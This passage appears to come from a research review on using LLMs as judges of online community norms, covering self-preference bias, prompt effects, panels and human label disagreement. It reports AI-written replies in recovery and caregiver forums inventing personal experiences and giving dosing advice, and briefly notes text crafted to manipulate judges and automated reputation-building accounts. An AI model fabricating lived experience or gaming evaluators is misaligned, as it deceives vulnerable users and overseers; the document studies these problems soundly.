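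The effect of length probably depends on what the norm requires. A longer reply has more chances to include hope or validation, but also to include something forbidden. The opioid-recovery judge for information overload sometimes marked replies as failing just because they were long. Researchers can test for this by shortening or reformatting some replies without changing their substance, then counting how many labels change.

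### Text from the same model or family

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor answers from their own model family by comparing how judges from different families rated the same answers. Each family's answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges. Using the same answers matters because a Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers because they are better. In their data, simply checking whether each judge preferred its own family's answers mostly measured answer quality, with a correlation of 0.95.

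The bias also affects yes-or-no labels, though less severely. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models label one another's responses, and their own, on one criterion at a time. They started with criteria that a computer program can check, such as whether a response avoids commas. That let them calculate

self-preference ratio = wrong-pass rate on the judge's own responses / wrong-pass rate on unrelated models' responses

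A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instructions like the one about commas, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was significant for only two. On programming problems, most judges were significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, though its labels were 97% accurate, so it made few errors. Its ratio may be high partly because a strong programmer's mistakes are hard to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared responses of similar difficulty, the ratio was lower in most groups, between 7 and 15.

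On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 scored its own responses almost 5 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain. For the smallest Gemma model, the difference was almost 11 points. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy, which suggests it may also affect judgments about norms on tone and support. No human labels existed for these responses, so the researchers used a majority vote of five models as the reference.

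Not every model favors itself. The two Llama judges were stricter with their own medical responses than with other models'. *Play Favorites* (2025) likewise found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. However, Awuni and colleagues found a small family bias in Llama.

The cause is also unsettled. One explanation is that a judge favors text it finds predictable. Awuni and colleagues found that a judge assigned about twice the probability to each word fragment in an answer from its own model family as to one in another family's answer. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. Pombal and colleagues found that the bias was more strongly linked to the judge's ability to recognize its own writing than to predictability.

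Self-preference affects a conformity rate only through replies that break the norm. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 20% of other models' violations and 30% of its own. If 40% of every model's replies break the norm, the judge's own model appears to conform 4 percentage points more often than the others. If only 2% break it, the difference is 0.2 points. The bias therefore matters little for a rarely broken norm, like the one against self-promotion, but it could decide a close comparison on prescriptive guidance, where violations are more common.

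An overlap between judge and tested model also doesn't prove self-preference. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all 600 answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient judge. It may have favored answers from a related model, or it may be lenient with all answers. Answers from a second company's model would have helped distinguish these explanations, and *LoSoNA* at least included such answers.

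### The wording and format of the prompt

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt had more detailed instructions, a step-by-step procedure and more worked examples than their minimal one. Accuracy barely changed, but average leniency fell from 81% to 52%. By the formula above, a judge that gets 20% of texts wrong would overstate the conformity rate by more than 12 points with the minimal prompt and by about 1 point with the longest. Someone who improves a prompt halfway through a study could therefore report a decline in conformity that never happened.

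Changing the level of detail altered 2.5% of verdicts overall, but 17.5% of those on the 47 most ambiguous answers. Judging whether content follows norms probably involves more ambiguous cases than grading exam questions with an answer key.

The rating scale can also bias a judge's scores. When the same researchers had judges rate how toxic sentences were, ratings on a scale from −3 to 3 were on average 0.31 points too high after conversion to a 7-point scale. They suspect that the judges treated 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Longer prompts that explained the scores reduced the problem. A shift of that size could noticeably change a conformity rate that depends on a cutoff.

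Paraphrasing the grading instructions can change which judges look strict. When Sunkavalli did this, the judges' ranking from lenient to strict stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56).

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a small model could predict a judge's verdicts better than chance from the wording of the criterion alone, without seeing the response. This does not by itself show bias. Some criteria are easier to meet than others, so a small model could also predict a perfect judge's verdicts better than chance.

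Scoring several criteria in one prompt can cause errors because a good or bad overall impression may influence every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. In Sunkavalli's test, scoring each aspect of an essay in a separate call roughly halved this effect. That result supports the opioid-recovery study's use of separate calls. But Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges scored one criterion at a time, so separate calls may not reduce every bias.

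### Repeated runs and new versions

A judge can also label the same text differently when the prompt hasn't changed. In a large study, this hardly affects the overall rate. If 5% of the 17,341 opioid-recovery replies were so borderline that the judge effectively chose between the two labels at random, the conformity rate from one run would still usually be within 0.2 percentage points of the average over many runs. Individual labels would be less dependable than the overall rate, which matters to a moderator deciding about one post.

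New model versions cause bigger problems, as the GPT-3.5 update did in the Reddit test. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

| Change of judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

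All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions. Successive versions of Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter. Agreement with the human scores also changed in four of the five cases, rising with some newer judges and falling with others.

Keeping the old version isn't always possible. The provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 in the middle of the study, before the model had scored any of the English essays. Sunkavalli instead proposes keeping a fixed set of texts and having every new version score them again. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the smallest change would have required about 100. A yes-or-no label carries less information than a score out of 1,000, so a study of norms would probably need more texts.

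### Do the usual remedies work?

In Sunkavalli's study, setting the temperature to 0 removed 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model. But no judge's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000, so the strict judges were still strict.

Asking judges to reason before answering has had mixed results. In Soumik's pairwise test, asking for step-by-step analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 7.3 percentage points, but the gains for some other judges were small enough to be due to chance. Newer models already reason before answering, and users can adjust how much. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that this setting affected neither accuracy nor leniency, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't reduce self-preference on the instruction test.

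Choosing a judge from a different family than the tested models avoids the most obvious source of favoritism, but it doesn't help with errors that all families make, such as accepting incomplete tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives another example. People had marked 23 responses as not understandable, some because the responses contradicted themselves, and no judge caught more than 8. The judges included Jev, which works quite differently from an ordinary LLM.

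Shared errors also limit how much a panel of judges can reduce errors by voting. If three judges each wrongly pass 30% of violations, and their errors are independent, a majority vote passes about 22%. If they all make the same errors, the vote still passes 30%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real panels are from independence. Nine models from seven families had to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The number of independent judges that the panel is worth is

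effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when they agreed unanimously, they were right only 91% of the time.

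| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Other studies are more favorable to panels. In Pombal and colleagues' study, a vote of five judges from different model families reduced but did not eliminate self-preference, and accuracy did not fall. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding another prompt for the same one.

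These results are compatible because a panel can cancel out opposite biases but not shared ones. A panel is also a reasonable choice for researchers who don't know which judge is best. To find out, they need human labels, which they can also use to correct a single judge.

Correction worked fairly well on the Brazilian essays. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate how far Nova Lite scored below humans on average, then added that difference to its scores. The share of essays the judge wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%, while the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. As a result, the pass rate went from 55 points too low to 6 points too high. But the judge still misclassified 26% of the essays, so the correction improved the overall pass rate far more than the individual decisions.

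### The case against trusting LLM judges

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers adopted LLM judges before establishing that the judges measure the right thing. They borrow their terms from the social sciences, where a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result and valid if it captures the intended concept. A judge that passes every reply is perfectly reliable but not valid, because its verdicts don't depend on what the replies say.

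Using an LLM as a judge assumes that it can stand in for a human judge. The usual evidence is that its scores correlate with people's, but researchers often collected those human scores under vague or inconsistent instructions. For example, people rated the fluency of news summaries from 1 to 5 for a popular benchmark. Later studies validated LLM judges against those ratings while using other scales and, in some cases, a different definition of fluency or none at all. In such cases, a good correlation is weak evidence of what the judge is measuring.

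The second assumption is that LLMs are capable evaluators. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that models replace the given criteria with their own interpretations and confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. They also point out that a judge's explanation can sound plausible without describing how the judge reached its verdict. Text can also be written to manipulate a judge into giving it a better result than it deserves.

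The remaining assumptions are that LLM judges scale well and cost little. If related models generate the training data, guide the training and grade the result, a high score may reflect only their shared preferences. The low price also doesn't account for harm to others, such as annotators who lose work.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff are more positive, concluding that LLM judges are "broadly trustworthy in aggregate". Their judges' average ratings of sentiment and toxicity differed from people's by only 0.11 points on a 7-point scale. The judges' toxicity ratings were also much closer to people's than those of two widely used classifiers. This is good evidence that the second assumption isn't wrong in general. But the study tested fairly simple qualities of single sentences, and agreement with paid annotators doesn't establish that a judge can accurately rate whether a reply meets r/Methadone's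 expectations.

The two papers differ less on what researchers should do. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also recommend reporting the direction of errors, and they cite an analysis of language-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against people. Chehbouni and colleagues don't want to abandon LLM judges either, but they worry that cheap labels let researchers skip the slow work of deciding what a norm means. Three of them later helped write the LLJ Cards, which prompt researchers to consider whether to measure a concept at all.

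## Whose label is right when people disagree?

Human validation counts a judge's label as an error whenever it differs from the gold label, which assumes that the gold label is correct. This assumption is reasonable for checking whether a reply contains a link, but less so for a norm like "be civil".

Suppose three members of the gardening forum read the reply that begins "You have no idea how much water a cactus needs". Two call it civil and one calls it uncivil. The gold label follows the majority, so a judge that labels the reply uncivil counts as wrong. But whether the judge made a mistake depends on why the third member disagreed.

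### Slips, unclear norms and real disagreement

The third member may have misread the reply. If each of three people mislabels 5% of clear-cut replies at random, about 14% of those replies will get a split vote even though nobody disagrees about the norm. Researchers can catch many of these mistakes by asking people to label some replies again without telling them what the others chose.

The text or the norm may also be unclear. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the context needed to interpret something is missing, from vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined. More context helps with ambiguity. In *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat* (2023), three annotators agreed more often about which rules a message broke when they could see its context. Vagueness requires a better definition, such as one that specifies whether condescension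 counts as uncivil.

Sometimes people read the same thread, understand the same definition and still disagree, because one finds condescension hurtful and another finds it harmless. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) cites research in which, on average, more than a third of annotators disagreed with a "toxic" label, even after adjustment for careless errors. On one such task, a classifier's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the test accounted for labels from people outside the majority. More training might make annotators agree, but perhaps only by teaching them the researchers' view.

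### When moderators overrule each other

Moderators of the same forum disagree too. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke, et al., 2026) analyzes five years of moderation logs from 24 subreddits that chose to publish them. The logs record 4.3 million approvals and removals of about 3.7 million comments, by 783 human moderators and 67 bots. The researchers left out everything after ChatGPT's release. Many of the subreddits are political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, so they aren't typical of Reddit.

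A case is a comment and all the decisions about it. Alipour and colleagues call a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, made different decisions. For example, a bot might remove a comment, one person might restore it and another might remove it again. Alipour and colleagues treat the last decision as correct, which in this example is removal.

They report that one in seven cases is disputed, but the share of comments is probably lower. They divided the 578,251 disputed cases by the number of decisions instead of the number of comments, and those cases are probably decisions too. If so, at most about 8% of comments were disputed, because each disputed comment has at least two decisions. But the logs contain only about 1.15 decisions per comment, so most comments got a single decision, and nobody knows how often a second moderator would have disagreed.

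In 87% of the recorded disputes, a bot made the first decision and a person made the last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it was searching for "tren" to enforce a ban on a topic. About 8% of disputes began and ended with a human decision. Trolling and brigading (users of one subreddit descending on another) were more common among disputed cases than undisputed ones, probably because moderators have to guess what the user intended. Formatting violations were more common among undisputed cases.

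Moderators who reversed another moderator's decision had served 51 days longer on average than the person they overruled. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. But the gap is small, and seniority can bring authority as well as skill, so the final decision may not reflect better judgment.

They then tested six models on 24,000 cases, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of approvals and removals. Each model received a comment along with the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. Random guessing would score about 0.5. Llama 70B did best overall, ahead of GPT-5 Mini and a Gemini Flash model.

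| Type of case | Llama 70B's macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.61 |
| Disputed, bot involved | 0.59 |
| Disputed, humans only | about 0.51 |
| Undisputed, bot involved | about 0.51 |

Llama did almost as well on disputes involving a bot as on undisputed human decisions, presumably because a keyword filter's mistakes are easy to recognize. It did little better than guessing on disputes that involved only people. It did just as badly on undisputed cases involving a bot, but people may never have checked many of those decisions, so some of the "correct" labels could be a filter's mistakes.

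Alipour and colleagues also estimated how much a comment's text reveals about the final decision, using a small trained model:

PVI = log₂ p(decision given the text) − log₂ p(decision)

Pointwise V-information (PVI) measures how much the text helps a model predict the actual decision. Suppose half of all comments are removed. If the model gives the actual decision a probability of 80% after reading the text, PVI is 0.68. If the probability is only 25%, PVI is −1, which means the text was misleading. Disputes between humans had lower PVI than undisputed human decisions across almost the whole range.

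The researchers conclude that these cases are inherently hard and that better models may not be enough. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the measure depends on which model is used. The model also sees only the comment's text, while moderators may look at the thread or the user's history. A stronger model with the same information might predict the final decision better, though no model can agree with both moderators when they make opposite decisions.

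### When both labels are reasonable

One person can also think that either label is reasonable for a reply. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most studies make each person pick one label, which is called forced choice. The paper proposes asking for every label the person considers reasonable, which it calls a response set.

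Forced-choice labeling, where people must pick one label, loses information. If 70% of people label a reply civil and 30% uncivil, each person may be certain, or everyone may find both labels reasonable and pick "civil" 70% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels can't distinguish these possibilities unless the instructions tell people what to do when both labels seem reasonable.

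This can make the worse judge look better. Suppose the gardening forum has 60 clearly civil replies, 20 clearly uncivil ones and 20 borderline ones that members think could be either. When members have to choose, they call the borderline replies civil. Judge A gives the same single labels as the members, but marks "civil" as the only reasonable label for the borderline replies. Judge B marks both labels as reasonable for those replies, but picks "uncivil" when it has to choose. It also mislabels 4 of the clear replies.

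| What counts as agreement | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Same single label | 100% | 76% |
| Same result from response sets if borderline replies fail | 80% | 96% |
| Same result from response sets if borderline replies pass | 100% | 96% |

If the moderators want to catch anything that could reasonably count as uncivil, the true conformity rate is 60%. Judge A's estimate is 80%, despite its perfect score under forced choice. Judge B's estimate is 60% if two of its four mistakes are on civil replies and two are on uncivil ones.

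Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Choosing a judge with forced-choice labels sometimes led to one that performed 31% worse than the judge chosen with response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which compared eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh under forced choice on a task about toxic comments, but Mistral Small was the best judge according to the response sets. In a task on the fluency of summaries, choosing a judge by one forced-choice measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries, an error large enough to make a conformity rate useless.

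An important limitation is that the people in these datasets had given only single labels, while the models gave both single labels and response sets. The researchers therefore simulated people's response sets by assuming that some share of those who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and they tried a range of shares. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as the researchers' own measure until that share reached about 20–30%. The experiments show that forced choice can do serious damage, but not how often it does so in practice.

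Researchers can address this fairly easily by adding a "could be either" option with instructions for when to use it. If they already have forced-choice labels, they can collect both forced-choice labels and response sets for a small subset of texts. In the experiments, doing this for 100 texts worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every text.

### Who should supply the labels?

Outside annotators are cheap and easy to recruit, and have no stake in a forum's disputes. But they may not know the forum's unwritten norms or share its members' tastes, as was the case with the crowdworkers in the Wikipedia study.

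Domain experts are the best labelers for norms about accuracy and safety because they can recognize bad science or a dangerous dose, which most community members can't. But an expert in addiction medicine may not know what people on r/Methadone expect from a reply, and experts also disagree with one another.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how often experts and crowdworkers disagreed in a dataset of chatbot comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts. The main analysis uses the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The experts' label still differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these comparisons, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

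Yet the crowdworkers' and experts' labels ranked the six chatbots in the same order, because most of the disagreements canceled out. Switching from one group's labels to the other's changed a chatbot's win rate by less than 3 percentage points. A conformity rate could be similarly stable, unless one group is consistently stricter than the other. The choice of group had more effect on how good the judges appeared. All three LLM judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points. A researcher who validates a judge only with crowdworkers could therefore overestimate how well it agrees with experts.

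Knowledge of a community can matter as much as professional training. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a study in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who were not.

Moderators know a forum's history and make its removal decisions, so they are the obvious choice to label content in a study of what the forum would remove. But there are few of them, and they sometimes have a personal stake. Complaints about moderators and their policies were a prominent theme among the disputed comments that Alipour and colleagues studied. Moderators may also offer less insight into norms that nobody enforces, such as giving hope.

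Ordinary members can say what they value in a reply, including things that moderators never act on. But those who volunteer for a study may be the most active members, and the volunteers won't include people who left because of hostility. A majority may also enjoy jokes at a minority's expense.

The people a norm protects are often the best judges of whether a reply hurts or helps them. In the gardening forum, they might be beginners who ask basic questions. But the people a norm protects can be hard to recruit, and they don't all agree. What they want may also differ from the norm, as with advice about doses in the opioid-recovery forums.

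Asking more accessible people to guess what such a group would think can be less accurate than asking its members. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 online comments. At least 50 women, 50 men and 50 non-binary people said whether they found a comment toxic. Other people then estimated what percentage of one of these groups would find it toxic. Their estimates were less accurate for groups they didn't belong to, especially when women estimated men's answers and less so when men estimated women's.

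Whose label is right depends on the norm. Moderators can judge whether a reply would stay up, clinicians whether its advice is safe, and the person who asked for help whether it was comforting. A study that measures several norms may need different annotators for each, and it should report who they were.

### Keeping the distribution of labels

A majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement even within one group. Suppose 60% of members would accept each of 100 replies. By majority vote, the conformity rate is 100%, but the average member objects to 40 of the replies. Researchers can report both the majority rate and the average share of members who accept a reply. With a few hundred replies, even three labels per reply give a fairly precise estimate of that average.

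Like averaged scores, majority labels can make a judge look better. In *The Culture Within*, each judge agreed with about 86% of individual human labels, but with 90% of majority labels on the 20 responses that three people each labeled. With so few responses, the difference may be due to chance.

A judge can estimate the share of people who would choose each label instead of giving a single answer. One way to compare its estimate with people's labels is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

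D = Σ h × ln(h / j)

A judge's predictions can be scored by KL divergence, the sum of h × ln(h/j) over all labels, where h is the share of people who chose a label and j is the share the judge predicted. A perfect prediction scores 0. If people are split 60–40, a judge that predicts 70–30 scores 0.02 and one that predicts 90–10 scores 0.31. Comparing only majority labels would rate the two judges equally, because both favor the label most people chose. Guerdan and colleagues found that KL divergence often worked best when the only labels available came from people who had to pick a single option. But running a judge ten times and counting its answers doesn't necessarily give a good estimate of people's views, since a judge can give the same answer every time to a question that divides a community.

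### Separate judges for separate groups

A distribution shows how many people disagree but not who they are. Gordon and colleagues developed jury learning to let a classifier's user decide whose views count. They used a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity on a scale of 0 to 4, with five people rating each comment. Their model predicts how each person would rate a new comment, based on the comment's text, the person's earlier ratings and the groups the person belongs to.

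The user then specifies a jury of 12, for example six women and six men. The program draws people who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this 100 times with different people and takes the median of the 100 averages. A median of at least 1 ("slightly toxic") counts as toxic.

The composition of a jury can decide the result. Suppose beginners in the gardening forum rate the cactus reply 1.4 for incivility on average, and experienced gardeners rate it 0.7. A jury of six beginners and six experienced gardeners averages 1.05, so the reply fails. With five beginners and seven experienced gardeners, the average is 0.99 and it passes.

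An ordinary classifier's predictions differed from individual people's ratings by an average of 0.90 points. Adding information about people's groups reduced this error to 0.81, and jury learning, which also uses information about the individuals, reduced it to 0.61. People in the same demographic group evidently differ a lot, so one beginner's ratings can't represent those of all beginners. But group differences also mattered. The ordinary classifier's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.87 for white annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.60 for jury learning.

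Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, to design juries, and could analyze 16 of the designs. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on somewhat more divisive comments. Some of the changes may have come from a more accurate model rather than the choice of jurors. It's also hard to say whether the new decisions were better, because that depends on whether one accepts the jury. Someone could choose jurors to get a particular result, so Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing a jury's composition.

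In an "LLM jury", by contrast, the jurors are models. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), for example, selects them for each text according to how reliable they are likely to be. Such a jury may be more accurate, but it doesn't give any group of people a say.

Newer language models can estimate a group's views without a dataset of individual ratings. Amin and colleagues had a GPT model estimate how many women would find a comment toxic, and a single estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. The models did worse on smaller and more specific groups, so a small forum with its own in-jokes is probably one of the harder cases. People also did better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would see differently. Turning on a model's reasoning could make its estimates worse, Amin and colleagues found, because the model sometimes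 applied its own definition of toxicity instead of estimating what the group would say.

Separate judges also need separate validation. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators with different views, and ran their version of the alternative annotator test on the combined labels. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did. They recommend a separate variant of the test for each perspective. For the gardening forum, researchers could similarly calibrate the judge separately on beginners' and experienced gardeners' labels, then report both conformity rates.

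### Reporting disputed texts separately

The simplest alternative to a single majority label is to report the disputed texts as their own category. Suppose three members label 200 of an AI model's replies, and the researchers have them recheck labels that might be mistakes. All three accept 140 replies, all three reject 30, and they split on the other 30. The conformity rate is between 70% and 85%, depending on how the forum would resolve the disputed replies. To extend this range to thousands of replies, the researchers can correct the LLM judge's conformity rate twice, counting the disputed replies in the calibration sample once as failures and once as passes.

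Dropping the disputed replies would be a mistake, because the resulting rate of 82% (140 of 170) would favor an AI model that writes many borderline replies. Evaluators should also report the judge's accuracy separately for disputed and undisputed replies, since mistakes on undisputed replies are more worrying.

The range can change which of two models scores higher. If a second model's rate is between 74% and 80%, it does better than the first when disputed replies count as failures and worse when they count as passes. More labels from the same judge wouldn't settle which model follows the norm more often, because that depends on how much condescension the forum decides to accept.

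## Can a text conform to the norms and still harm the community?

A reply can do harm even when everyone agrees that it follows a norm. Suppose the gardening forum expects members to back up advice with their own experience, and an AI writes about a cactus, "I killed two of these before I learned to stop watering in winter." A panel of members would probably label this reply as conforming. But the AI has never owned a cactus, so its story gives a beginner a false reason to trust the advice.

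### What the experts found

Mittal and colleagues looked for problems like this in the opioid-recovery replies. Three of them, all with clinical expertise in substance use research, reread the 50 posts and replies used to validate the judge for each norm. Two listed their concerns separately. The third compared the lists with the replies, merged overlapping items and added missing ones.

Many of the problems came from replies that followed a norm, at least on the surface.

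| Norm the reply followed | What GPT-4 wrote | The experts' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Share lived experience | A claim to have quit Suboxone | It creates false solidarity and misplaced trust |
| Validate, affirm, normalize | That wanting to stop medication was "completely valid" | It doesn't mention the risks of stopping |
| Use coded language | "Addicts", "clean" and "user" | These words can stigmatize people |
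| Instill hope | "Recovery is a journey, not a destination" | A cliché can seem to dismiss someone's distress |
| Reduce isolation | That many local support groups exist | It doesn't name one or say how to reach it |
| Avoid a limited response | Long, detailed guidance for people describing high-risk drug use | The length doesn't suit the urgency |

The reply about stopping medication is especially worrying because stopping methadone or buprenorphine raises the risk of relapse and overdose. The experts would have preferred a gentle question about why the person wanted to stop. A judge that checks only for validation would likely pass the reply, since it validates the person's feelings.

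The experts also objected to token sympathy. When someone complained about their clinic, GPT-4 called the situation "unfortunate" and went straight to appeals, patient advocacy programs and second opinions. The experts thought this could leave the person feeling unheard, partly because the advice sent them back to the clinic that had upset them. This case is less clear, since someone in a dispute with a clinic might want a plan, and nobody asked the posters what they thought of the replies.

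The experts identified kinds of harm but didn't count them, so the review doesn't show how common they are. Neither the review nor the conformity rates include a comparison with human-written text, even though members give bad advice too. For example, some of the unpopular comments in the study told people to quit opioids cold turkey.

### Norms that assume a human author

Mittal and colleagues point out that a norm like sharing lived experience presumes a human author. A story about quitting Suboxone is useful partly because it is evidence that what worked for one person might work for another.

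Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, studied personal stories in two forums for people caring for relatives with dementia. In one story, a family thought that turning off the stove would keep the commenter's mother safe, but she found another way to use it. The story warns other families about something that really happened, whereas a model could invent the same sentence with no incident behind it.

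Goel and colleagues also prompted three small models to reply to caregivers as a peer would. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes wrote, "I've been in similar situations." GPT-4o mini tended to generalize, as in "Many caregivers share these feelings", and MedGemma reflected the person's worry back to them. First-person singular pronouns made up 4.2% of the words in human replies, 1.7% in Llama's and 0.2% in GPT-4o mini's. These models can evidently write sympathetic replies without inventing personal experiences. Yet the opioid study's definition of "share lived experience" would count Llama's false claim but not GPT-4o mini's more honest sentence.

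If researchers know that an AI wrote every reply, they can treat a pass on "share lived experience" as a sign that the reply probably made a false claim about its author. The opioid study's 30% conformity rate is then a rough and probably slightly high estimate of how often GPT-4 invented experiences.

This wouldn't work for posts collected from a real forum. A member who did quit Suboxone may have asked a chatbot to write up their story, so the same text could be true in one post and false in another.

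The effect of slang also depends on who uses it. Members of recovery forums sometimes jokingly call each other "high-functioning addicts", and the joke works because the speaker belongs to the group. A chatbot doesn't, so the same phrase can come across as an insult. A judge that only checks for community vocabulary will pass the phrase in both cases.

### When norms conflict in one reply

One GPT-4 reply was written as if by someone who had started on 2 mg, found this a bit high, and now recommended a lower dose. It satisfied the norm "share lived experience" but violated "avoid prescriptive guidance". Counting this as one pass and one failure understates the problem, because the invented experience makes the dosing advice more convincing.

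The judges found lived experience in 30% of replies and prescriptive guidance in 35%. Mittal and colleagues report these rates separately, so the share of replies with both could be from 0% to 30%. If the two were independent, it would be about 10%, or 1,800 replies. Each reply already has a label for both norms, so the researchers could count the overlap without more labeling.

Norms can also conflict within a single reply. GPT-4 told one person to trust their instincts about stopping medication, then added that most experts recommend staying on it. The first statement validates the person and the second is medically cautious, but together they do little to help the person decide.

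In other cases, GPT-4 followed the norm against prescriptive guidance too closely. It hedged about the benefits and risks of treatment even when someone seemed to need urgent medical attention. Telling the person to seek treatment that day might have broken the norm, if read strictly, but it would have been better advice. To judge such replies well, a forum would have to decide which norm takes priority in an emergency.

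### What moderators object to

Some objections to AI-written posts have little to do with their wording. Of the fifteen moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed, nine said such posts fell short of their forums' quality standards, which an LLM judge could at least try to check. But ten worried about the effect on relationships and human connection. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive said that even an accurate AI answer misses the forum's purpose, which is "for people to write in their own words". A moderator of r/WritingPrompts said that members come to practice writing, and they get no practice if ChatGPT writes the story.

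These objections would still apply to a reply that passed every check in the opioid study. They may not be typical of Reddit, though, because Lloyd and colleagues interviewed moderators from forums that restrict AI, and did so in 2023. The researchers expect that better models could resolve some complaints about accuracy and prose. Objections to the use of AI itself could also fade if people come to see it as they see a spellchecker, or grow stronger if people seek out forums without it.

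Some of the moderators accept certain uses of AI. One from r/AskHistorians considered it perfectly acceptable for an expert on German history to write an answer in German and have ChatGPT translate it, because the ideas are the expert's own. ChatGPT could also write a similar answer from scratch, and a judge that reads only the result may not be able to tell the two answers apart.

*PeerPen* (2026) compares AI-written drafts with AI revisions of a supporter's own words in online mental health support, to learn how each affects the supporter's sense of authorship. Participants worried about how AI assistance could affect trust in the community.

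Sometimes the harm is visible only across many posts. A moderator of r/news told Lloyd and colleagues about an attempt to sway opinion with accounts that had first built up their reputation scores through automated commenting. Each of those early comments could have been harmless, so a judge labeling comments one at a time might pass them all, and the forum's conformity rate would rise as the campaign grew. Six of the fifteen moderators said they look at a suspicious poster's account, including past behavior and sudden changes in writing style. Researchers could also sample accounts and read each one's posts together.

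Large numbers of acceptable posts can also crowd out better ones. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) describes this problem from the perspective of an r/AskHistorians moderator. Reddit's voting system favors early answers, but experts need time to write thorough ones, so AI-written answers can appear first and draw attention away from the experts. A conformity rate doesn't count the answers that experts decided not to write.

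### What the rules about AI require

*AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) compared the posted rules of 227,737 subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The share with a rule about AI doubled from 0.6% to 1.2%. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, it rose from 8.4% to 17.1%.

The 2023 figures are much lower than the 4% and 20% in the interview study. The interview study's figures came from a rough text search and probably covered only subreddits with posted rules. For *AI Rules?*, the researchers had GPT-4o mini identify the rules and revised its prompt until its labels agreed closely with a person's. Early on, the model mistakenly counted a ban on bots as a rule about AI.

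The November 2024 data contain 4,458 rules about AI. A rule can belong to more than one of these categories.

| What the rule does | Share of AI rules |
|---|---|
| Bans AI content completely | 55% |
| Bans it with exceptions | 24% |
| Allows some uses | 19% |
| Requires disclosure | 18% |
| Requires posts to use AI | 1% |

An LLM judge usually can't tell from the text alone whether a post breaks a ban on AI content or a disclosure rule. A post that doesn't mention AI breaks a disclosure rule if a chatbot wrote it but not if a person did. Learning that a chatbot wrote a comment can change how members see it, even after they have read it. Lloyd and colleagues note in their interview study that members of r/changemyview were outraged to learn that researchers had been posting AI-written comments there without disclosing it.

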